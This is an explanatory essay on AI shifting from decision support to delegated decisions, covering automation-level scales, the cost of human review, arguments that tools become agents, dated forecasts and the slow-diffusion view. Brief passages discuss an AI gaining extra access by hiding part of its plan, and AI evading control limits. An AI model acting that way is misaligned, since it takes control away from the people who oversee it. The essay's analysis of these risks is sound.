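# From AI that advises to AI that decides: the forecasts, the evidence and the risks

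## What separates advising, acting with approval and acting alone

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make choices that people would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first or whether a company pays a bill. An ordinary program with a fixed rule can refuse a loan without artificial intelligence. Many AI systems offer only decision support: the system informs or recommends, and a person makes the choice and carries it out. In a delegated decision, the system makes the choice and carries it out on someone's behalf without that person's prior approval. AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for running code, sending messages or making payments, can provide decision support or make delegated decisions. Forecasters disagree about how many of the world's decisions will pass to such systems, how soon, and whether they should.

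Some of that disagreement is about words. "AI will make the decisions" could describe a program that prepares a payment for a manager to sign, or one that sends the money overnight and reports it afterward. Engineers faced the same ambiguity with robots and aircraft decades ago, and people who write about AI still use the automation scales those engineers drew up.

### Ten levels of automation

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied teleoperators, undersea vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. An operator could record the motions for unscrewing a nut, then press one button to make the arm repeat them and another to stop it. This arrangement falls somewhere between manual and automatic control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) divided the range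 between the two into ten levels.

Their table ran to three pages, and later authors mostly print a short version. The table below paraphrases the one in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a US expert panel on automation for air traffic controllers, and adds an example. In the example, a supplier has sent a company an invoice for €4,000 of office chairs, and an AI system handles some part of what happens next.

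| Level | What the computer does | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | A clerk decides what to do and makes the payment |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The AI lists them: pay now, pay on the due date, pay part, query, reject |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves two: pay now or query |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends paying; the clerk makes the transfer |
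| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It pays once the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays in an hour unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and reports that evening |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It pays; the clerk learns of it by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It pays and sends a notice only when its own criteria call for one |
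| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It pays, and the clerk has no say and gets no report |

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support. At level 5 the system moves the money, but the clerk still makes the choice. Delegated decisions begin at level 6.

Levels 5 and 6 might show a clerk the same recommendation and nearly the same buttons, but they differ in what happens when the clerk doesn't respond. If the clerk is off sick, an invoice at level 5 stays unpaid until somebody approves it, while at level 6 the system pays it at the end of the hour unless somebody vetoes it.

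Writers on military robots make the same distinctions in shorter terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by the human's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot does both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

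In the invoice example, the clerk is in the loop if nothing takes effect until the clerk approves it, as at level 5. With the one-hour veto, the clerk is on the loop, because the system acts by itself while the clerk watches and can stop it. Paying first and reporting in the evening is harder to classify. The clerk is out of the loop for this €4,000 payment unless the bank can recall the transfer, but a clerk who dislikes the report can still switch the system off before the next invoice arrives.

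Whether a person really supervises a system also depends on how much they can check, not on their job title. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively outside human control. Similarly, an hour is enough for one clerk to review an invoice and decide whether to veto it, but if the clerk has three thousand to review in that hour, the supervision is a formality.

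### Four stages, each with its own level

The table omits one ordinary use of AI, which is summarising. Suppose the system only summarises the invoice, giving the sender, the purpose, the amount and the due date. This is level 1 on a scale based on who makes the choice, because the AI has offered no options, even though it has done all the reading.

The air traffic panel had run into this problem with radar displays. It concluded that the ten levels describe how far a machine takes over selecting decisions and actions, and it gave information a separate scale. A system ranks higher on that scale the more it filters what the operator sees, sends different information to different people, transforms raw data, estimates its own confidence, checks its sources against one another, and answers loosely worded requests. Transforming data might mean turning the positions and speeds of two aircraft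 into a time to contact or, in an accounts office, turning a due date and a late-payment clause into a priority score.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. Software at one company might collect every invoice, compare it with the purchase order and flag that the supplier's bank details changed last week, after which a clerk decides whether to pay and types in the transfer by hand. The first two stages are almost fully automated and the last two are manual. At another company, a manager might read the paper contracts each January and choose which landlords and insurers to pay, after which the bank sends the money automatically every month. Only the last stage is automated there. Both companies could be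 described as having "automated their payments", even though they automated different stages.

How high a task should go on the scale depends on the consequences of a mistake. The National Research Council panel proposed a ceiling on automation that falls as uncertainty and risk rise. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable consequences, so a machine may do it. The panel wanted less automation for instructions to pilots, because a pilot may be unable to comply or may get the instruction wrong. Almost three decades later, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, made a similar point about AI agents. It calls for tighter limits on authority where an action is hard to undo, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than where it is easy to undo, such as drafting an email. It also considers how easily someone can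 check the result, which the panel did not stress. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so it matters less who or what produced it. Open-ended research needs either a worker whom the delegator trusts or extensive supervision.

None of these scales gives precise measurements. The panel described its levels as qualitative and relative, so the step from 4 to 5 can't be compared numerically with the step from 8 to 9. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

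A single coarse scale still works better for some purposes. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software developers at Microsoft, uses five levels instead of the four-stage scheme to give one comparable number to tasks as different as testing code and mentoring a colleague. The levels are no AI, AI that suggests, AI that acts once the developer approves, AI that decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and full automation. The paper also marks two boundaries between levels. At the "action boundary", the AI goes from suggesting work to producing it. At the "decision-making boundary", the developer's approval goes from required to optional. In the invoice example, the AI crosses the action boundary when it goes from recommending payment to paying after approval, and the decision-making boundary when it goes from paying after approval to paying unless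 vetoed.

### How advice becomes a decision

The boundary between advising and deciding is clear in theory but less so in an office, because whoever prepares a decision has already made part of it.

Say the company has forty invoices waiting and enough cash to pay ten this week. The AI sorts them by urgency, and a manager approves payments from the top of the list until the money runs out. She could have chosen different invoices, but the chair supplier came fourteenth and will wait because somebody, perhaps a programmer at the software company, defined urgency by late fees and not by how badly a small supplier needs the money. A pre-ticked "approve" box has a similar effect, since it makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing. Filtering goes further, because if the system sets aside an invoice as a duplicate and never displays it, the manager can't decide whether to pay it, even though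 the system is nominally only advising.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the same mechanism in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). By the time a system makes a recommendation, it has usually already decided which data matter and what to infer from them. If the person then accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, which researchers call automation bias, the process is in effect automatic. The paper calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019).

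The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England. In 2017 it began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the score. The tool fell below level 4 on the ten-level scale because it supplied information, a risk category, rather than recommending an action. The EDPS still worried that heavy reliance could make the tool the decision-maker in practice. It proposes presuming that a system is automated wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and supervising it as though it ran by itself. Whether a court would call the result an automated decision is a separate legal question.

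An AI that ranks options and writes the first draft is not necessarily making the decision. Human assistants do the same work, and a minister's private secretary does not run the ministry by doing it. A person who reads the advice, has other information and sometimes refuses is still deciding. Frequent agreement proves little, because officers would often follow an accurate score, and would also follow a bad one if they had stopped thinking about it. Cases in which the advice is wrong are better evidence. If the person catches a fair share of them, requiring their approval provides some protection against the system's errors.

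### Four claims inside one forecast

A prediction that AI "will decide" by a certain year can mean that AI will be able to decide well, that laws and institutions will permit it to, that people will actually let it, or that nobody will be able to intervene. Forecasters often switch between these meanings. In the 2012 debate over autonomous weapons, for example, Human Rights Watch reported that some military and robotics experts thought fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, while military officials generally said that humans would keep some supervision over lethal force. Both could be right, because the experts were talking about ability and the officials about permission.

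Ability is the easiest to test. Someone could give the AI a thousand old invoices, including known frauds, and count how many it wrongly pays. The result can change with the next model, so forecasts about ability soon go out of date. A machine that can do a job also should not necessarily be given it. The National Research Council panel expressly rejected the availability of technology as a sufficient reason to automate, and said automation should also meet a legitimate need of the system or its operators.

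Permission changes only as fast as legislatures, regulators and company boards act, and the evidence for it is in documents such as a statute, an insurance contract or a rule that any payment above €5,000 needs a human signature. People may never permit full autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it would mean trusting an agent with moral decisions, and because present agents handle these poorly, they leave open whether it is something "we ever choose to permit". Better agents would weaken that objection, but would not persuade people who object to machine decisions on principle. Permission can also come before a system is able to do the job well. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, let an algorithm standardise school grades after the pandemic had closed exam halls, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

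The best evidence of what people actually let AI do would be records of approval settings and of how often anyone uses the veto. Surveys are weaker evidence. Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. They classified 1,535 answers from 448 people by the highest level of autonomy each answer would accept. In 74% of answers, the developer's approval stayed compulsory or the AI had an even smaller role. Another 10% accepted an optional veto, and 16% full automation. The 74% is probably a little high, because the researchers counted answers that fell between two levels at the lower one.

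The same survey gives some reason to treat the two boundaries as separate steps. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. They were less willing to make their own approval optional when they identified more with the task, and more willing when the task was more demanding. The effects are modest and their margins of error overlap, so this is a hint at most. People can also hand over more or less in practice than they say they want to. Durham's officers formally kept the decision but often followed the score anyway.

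People's ability to intervene depends on time, access and authority. Oversight, the ability of people to notice, stop and correct what a system does, can be missing even where the rules require it. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) says that the effectiveness of oversight depends on its design and on how an organisation runs it, and asks for more formal, fail-safe arrangements where the risk to people is high. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management concept of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can handle, and argue that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably watch before fatigue and errors set in.

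This last condition has no clear start date, because it can arise without anyone deciding on it. A company can keep its rule that a clerk reviews every payment while the number of payments grows tenfold, and at some point the clerk no longer reviews them all. Policy documents won't show when that happens. An auditor could test for it by slipping a false invoice into the queue, then checking whether anyone notices before the money goes out and whether that person has the access rights to stop it.

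## The case that AI will soon decide as well as advise

People who expect AI to start making decisions mostly point to the expense and delay of human approval. A company that has a clerk approve every payment must pay the clerk and wait for the answer, while a competitor that drops the approval avoids both. If the software is good enough, they argue, the first company will eventually drop its approvals too or lose business.

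The argument developed as a reply to a proposal for keeping AI in an advisory role. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. It works out which action would best serve some aim and explains the result to a person, whereas an agent also takes the action. He argued that programmers could leave out that last step and keep most of the benefit. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not leave it out, because agents will be worth more money than tools and will also become more intelligent.

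### The slow human step

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance. Speeding up one step of a process saves at most the time that step used to take. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision at a high-frequency trading firm, better software can at most double how fast the firm decides. In general, if the person takes a fraction *h* of the total time, improvements everywhere else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

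Suppose an AI takes a minute to check an invoice and a clerk takes another minute to approve the payment. A new AI that works a hundred times as fast cuts the total from 120 seconds to 60.6, so the process is almost twice as fast. Removing the clerk's approval as well cuts the total to 0.6 seconds. With the old AI, removing it would only have halved the time. The faster the AI, the greater the speedup from removing the clerk's approval. Gwern adds that a company might accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

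The person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing and people, many of them weaker players, picked among the suggested moves. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

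The argument is that competition will spread the change from the first company to the rest. Gwern expects the same in war, and points to the US Air Force, which struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. AI companies are trying to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes a January 2025 blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

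Competition will push people out of decisions generally only if speed or labour cost matters a great deal to who wins. Speed does in high-frequency trading. It matters much less for an invoice due in thirty days, since the supplier won't care whether the money left at 9:00 or 9:01. A company with too many invoices can also hire a second clerk, which doubles the number paid even though each one takes as long as before. Spreadsheets and word processors still do nothing until somebody opens them, and no competing product that acts without being asked has replaced them.

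A company that drops its checks must also gain more than the extra mistakes cost it. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted faster than its staff could find the fault. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Even when a firm removes the person from each decision, people can keep considerable control. For example, a manager can let a trading program place orders without approval but set a daily loss limit that it cannot exceed.

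### What one check is worth

A company can work out whether its clerk's approval is worth the cost. Let *p* be the chance that a payment the AI proposes is wrong, *c* the share of wrong payments that the clerk catches, and *L* the loss when a wrong payment goes out. Each review costs *r* in wages and delay. Let *f* be the share of correct payments that the clerk blocks, and *M* the loss from blocking one, such as a late fee or an angry supplier.

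A review saves *pcL* on average, because it helps only when the AI is wrong and the clerk notices. It costs *r*, plus (1 − *p*)*fM* for the correct payments that the clerk blocks. Review therefore pays when

*pcL* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*fM*

The figures below are invented for illustration. In each row a review costs $5, the clerk blocks 2% of correct payments, and each of those mistakes costs $100.

| Situation | AI is wrong (*p*) | Clerk catches (*c*) | Loss (*L*) | Review saves | Review costs |
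|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre AI, alert clerk | 5% | 50% | $1,000 | $25.00 | $6.90 |
| Better AI, inattentive clerk | 0.5% | 10% | $1,000 | $0.50 | $6.99 |
| Same AI and clerk, far more at stake | 0.5% | 10% | $1,000,000 | $500.00 | $6.99 |

In the second row, the AI makes a tenth as many errors as in the first, and the clerk catches a fifth as large a share of them. Either change alone would make a review cost more than it saves. A review saves $2.50 with the better AI and a clerk who still catches half the errors, and $5 with the mediocre AI and the inattentive clerk. The two changes may well happen together, because a clerk who has seen 200 correct payments in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

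In the third row, review is again worth its cost, even though the clerk misses nine errors in ten. The break-even loss with the better AI and the inattentive clerk is about $14,000, so a company in that position should send only large payments to a person. The cost argument is therefore a good reason to expect delegation of frequent decisions with little money at stake, but not of all decisions. The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects the first disruption in work that is "approval-heavy" and "timing-sensitive". This fits the cost argument, because *r* is high in such work.

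The formula leaves out who pays for the mistake. Suppose a wrong decision costs $1 million, but the company bears only $10,000 of that and customers bear the rest. A review by the inattentive clerk now saves the company $5 and costs it $6.99, so the company drops the review, even though it would have saved the company and its customers $500 in total. If a law made the company liable for the full loss, it would keep the review, even if the software stayed the same.

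It also treats each payment as a separate risk, but software can repeat one mistake across ten thousand invoices in a night, and a company that would survive the average loss might not survive that one. Fraudsters also send more false invoices once they learn that nobody is looking, which raises *p*. However, the company has options between checking every payment and checking none. It could check a random sample, have a second AI look first, or delay payments so that a person can still reverse them. Some of these would cut the cost of oversight well below $5 a payment.

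### Whether acting makes AI more intelligent

Gwern's second argument is that a system which can act will also think better. Part of the argument is logical. An agent can always choose to only give advice, which makes it as good as a tool, and it does better where acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. Even then, the proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. The advantage could be tiny, and the harm from the agent's mistakes might outweigh it.

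The rest of the case is that programs learn faster when they can choose their own examples. A program that learns to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may call every animal a dog. If it can ask for more photographs of cats, it will learn faster because it can get the examples it is missing. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that did not appear in those games.

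Gwern uses "action" very broadly, though, to include choosing which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to study next. An AI could do all of these without having the power to pay an invoice. The argument is stronger for actions in the outside world, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, but even there an AI can learn a lot in a test environment before anyone gives it access to a bank account.

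The history of AI since 2017 only partly fits Gwern's argument. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate between Michael Burry, Jack Clark and others, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that most people in 2017 expected general intelligence to come from agents trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks. Those agents became superhuman only at particular games. General ability came from models trained to predict huge collections of existing data, which are closer to what Gwern calls a tool. Companies then built agents, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, on top of those models. Gwern's prediction that people would turn tools into agents has held up well. His account of where the intelligence would come from looks partly wrong, although he had himself called learning by trial and error "a terrible way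 to learn anything complex from scratch".

### When the best advice is to let the AI act

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion without relying on competition. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines a tool whose only job is to find the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. A good plan uses those resources effectively, and they include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan could be to let the AI pursue it directly, and that plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

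A company might ask its AI for the cheapest way to process 3,000 invoices a month. The AI could sensibly answer "Give me access to the bank account" without any desire for power, and a consultant who sold payment software would say much the same. Armstrong adds that the plan might be less explicit. It could involve copying the AI's software into an agent, or arranging the work so that people constantly consult the AI and always follow its advice, which would make it an agent in practice.

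The argument applies only if the AI's search includes plans about the AI itself. Google Maps compares only routes, so it can't recommend that it drive the car, but a general-purpose chatbot can recommend almost anything. The owner's instructions may also change which plan is best, if they count a loss of human control against a plan or rule out plans that extend the AI's own access. If the AI openly asks for the bank password, the company knows what it is being asked for and can refuse. A plan that gives the AI more access without the company noticing is more worrying, but it requires either an AI that gains by concealing part of its plan or people who follow its advice without looking into the consequences. There is no obvious reason for a tool that simply reports the most effective plan to hide part of it.

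### Predictions with dates

None of these arguments includes a date. The forecasts with dates use very different methods, and several cover only what AI will be able to do.

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked thousands of technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems so that people could "easily be in control" of most of the decisions in their lives that involve technology. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% of the 540 who replied said no and 44% said yes. The organisers called the canvassing nonscientific. They did not draw a random sample, so the results don't represent experts in general.

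The question's wording makes the split hard to use as a forecast of delegated decisions. Someone could answer no because they expected companies to manipulate their customers, even if a person still approved every decision. Elon University also describes the 44% as those who "hope or expect" that people will be in control, so some of them may not be predicting it. Judging in 2035 whether the canvassing was right will require agreeing on what "easily" and "most" mean. In Pew Research Center's edition of *The Future of Human Agency*, one of the optimists, the engineering researcher Erhardt Graeff, expects machines to make the vast majority of decisions and people to keep the most important ones. The media executive Tom Wolzein argues that unless legislators pass laws and somebody enforces them, companies seeking savings will "remove the human", even from systems with a button that lets a person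 step in.

Gartner's best-known forecast, published in June 2025, is that AI agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Gartner did not publish a method for the number or define a decision. An office worker makes hundreds of small choices a day, such as which email to answer or how to word a reply, and the percentage depends heavily on whether those count. The 0% must also exclude older software, because banks were refusing loans by computer long before 2024. Gartner sells advice to companies that are buying this technology, but the same announcement predicted that over 40% of agent projects would be canceled by the end of 2027. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really do.

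Gartner's other forecasts vary in how easy they are to check. In March 2025 it said that agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person by 2029, which call centres could measure from their own records. A year later it said that at least 80% of governments would use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028, but a government might count if it had installed one agent in one office. The forecast that falls due first, made in August 2025, was that 40% of companies' software applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%. An application could include an agent that decides nothing, because the feature might be switched off or might ask for approval every time.

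*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about AI systems taking over AI research, with numerical forecasts in its appendices. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some standing as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the next five years had mostly come true, though it lists several misses. The introduction's subtitle is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A story like this has to be specific about things nobody can know. On the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the scenario's guess about the AI's exact goal.

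The authors have since moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that the dates moved later during 2025. At the start of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Kokotajlo's own estimates were earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), show that his estimates soon moved earlier still.

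| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The test for a superhuman AI researcher is roughly the same but applies to research staff, and it is harder to meet. Both definitions depend on which option a company would hypothetically prefer, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when either kind of AI exists. The November estimate also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

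The biggest reason for the November change was a report by the research group METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended recent trends in different ways, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to versions that matched the new figure, gave a median of February 2027.

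A model that gave an event this low a probability three months beforehand has something wrong with it, and its authors looked for the fault without reaching firm conclusions. That is a reason for wide error bars as well as earlier dates. The underlying evidence is also hard to examine because Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz also expects fast progress, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the original scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's projected tasks were more than 100 times as long as those the companies'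 systems completed.

OpenAI's date is a target that the company can work towards. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that OpenAI expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called the second date an "internal goal" that the company might fail to meet. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

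OpenAI's account of its own staff shows that AI can take on much of the work while people still make the main decisions. By mid-August, its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An outsider checking the 2028 target could ask whether people still make those decisions. OpenAI describes the planned AI researcher as working "under human supervision", so the company could meet its target even if they do.

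The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the more sceptical commentators, arguing for a year and a half that AI's weak ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness. Early in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

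Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. AI still seems weak at asking profound new questions, and Patel granted that this matters in mathematics, where the goal is understanding. Patel argued that it matters less in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models, and it can measure that. Persistent trial and error, with wide knowledge of what others have tried, could then achieve a lot. Improvements found this way would spread to other fields because learning methods are general. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

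Critics replied that the hard part is turning a vague idea such as good judgement into a score that an AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and can't do the job of the podcast's video editor. The forecast is a judgement about what narrow progress in AI research will lead to, and its date doesn't come from a formal model.

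Patel's change of mind and the AI Futures Project's revision came within days of each other, and both rely on the METR report, so they are weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. Jack Clark had reached a similar view by May. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he described his "reluctant view" that AI research would become automated from end to end, though his company stands to profit if he is right. All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Concluding that AI will make decisions about loans or invoices also requires the cost argument, which is weakest where mistakes are most expensive.

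Some of these forecasts can soon be checked. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's forecasts for that year are AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

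## The case that people will keep deciding for decades

Even if AI can do every expert's job by the end of 2027, as Kokotajlo expects, a hospital would still have to buy the system, its insurer would have to agree to cover the system's mistakes, and in most places the law would still require a licensed doctor to sign prescriptions. People who expect a slow handover think steps like these will determine how long people keep making decisions, however good the software gets.

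Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

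### From a working model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three kinds of progress that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, that increase what AI can do. Innovation turns those methods into applications that businesses and consumers can use. Diffusion is the spread of those applications through the economy, which starts when someone decides to adopt one and continues as whole industries reorganize their work around it. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and society feels most of the effect only during diffusion.

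In an accounts office, the invention might be a model that can tell a genuine invoice from a forged one. The application is a program that connects the model to the company's bank and purchase records, keeps a log and handles pages scanned upside down. The company then has to buy the program, and the finance director has to change the rule that any payment above €5,000 needs a signature, which may mean persuading the auditor, the bank and the insurer first. Even if a better model made forgeries easier to catch, the finance director would still have to change that rule.

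Electricity is the usual precedent. *Health care has been slow to adopt Artificial Intelligence*, an article in CPSO Dialogue, the magazine of Ontario's medical regulator, points out that people could see in the 1880s that electricity would be revolutionary, yet most factories and households did not have it until the 1920s. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share their title with the essay, also use the example of factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building, and gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which took new buildings and new habits.

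Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the delay is longest where mistakes hurt people. One of their examples is a sepsis warning tool from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection. A hospital is unlikely to find a fault like that without trying the tool on its own patients, which takes time.

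In September 2025 the two authors restated the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that it does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so a disappointing or impressive model should not change anyone's mind about it. Many of the limits on AI, such as licensing laws, are outside the technology, and a system does not remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. The National Research Council panel was planning the automation of this service in 1998.

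The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because a company today can adopt AI with a subscription, while a factory in 1900 needed a new building. The newsletter concedes that AI companies can put a new capability into a product almost at once, but argues that having access to something is different from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. The example also supports the other side, because use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The barrier was habit, and one company removed it by changing a default setting. Barriers created by law or liability are harder to remove. A doctor who let a chatbot choose treatments would still face malpractice suits, a professional code and the rules on medical devices.

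### Control without approval

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly defend the claim that people will stay in control of AI, which is different from the claim that people will keep deciding. They expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of everybody's job. The methods in *AI as Normal Technology* include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when some measurement leaves its permitted range. None of these requires a person to approve each decision. A company that lets software pay its invoices overnight, audits 2% of them in the morning and caps the daily total at €50,000 has kept control in this sense, but it has delegated every payment decision to the software. The slower view is therefore compatible with a lot of delegation.

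The authors also think that control does not require alignment, meaning that an AI's goals match those of its owners. A bank limits what any one cashier can withdraw, and the limit works on dishonest cashiers too. In the newsletter they write that achieving this with AI does not seem "particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Their confidence rests partly on the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, which many other people reject. Someone who thinks an AI could become much better than its overseers at finding gaps in the limits has less reason to trust those limits.

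A related dispute is whether AI would make much better decisions than people where the future is hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think good teams with simple tools already get nearly everything out of the available data and the remaining error is mostly chance, so computers won't have the decisive advantage that fast calculation gives them in chess. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes tools and training as well as biology. Forecasting tournaments can test their prediction directly. If it holds, a board of directors has less to gain from letting AI decide its strategy than from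 letting AI handle its invoices.

Even then the board might hand it over informally. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big company decisions. Those executives would keep their titles, their authority to sign and their power to refuse. By the standard the EDPS applied to Durham's police officers, a chief executive who never refused would have left the decisions to the system.

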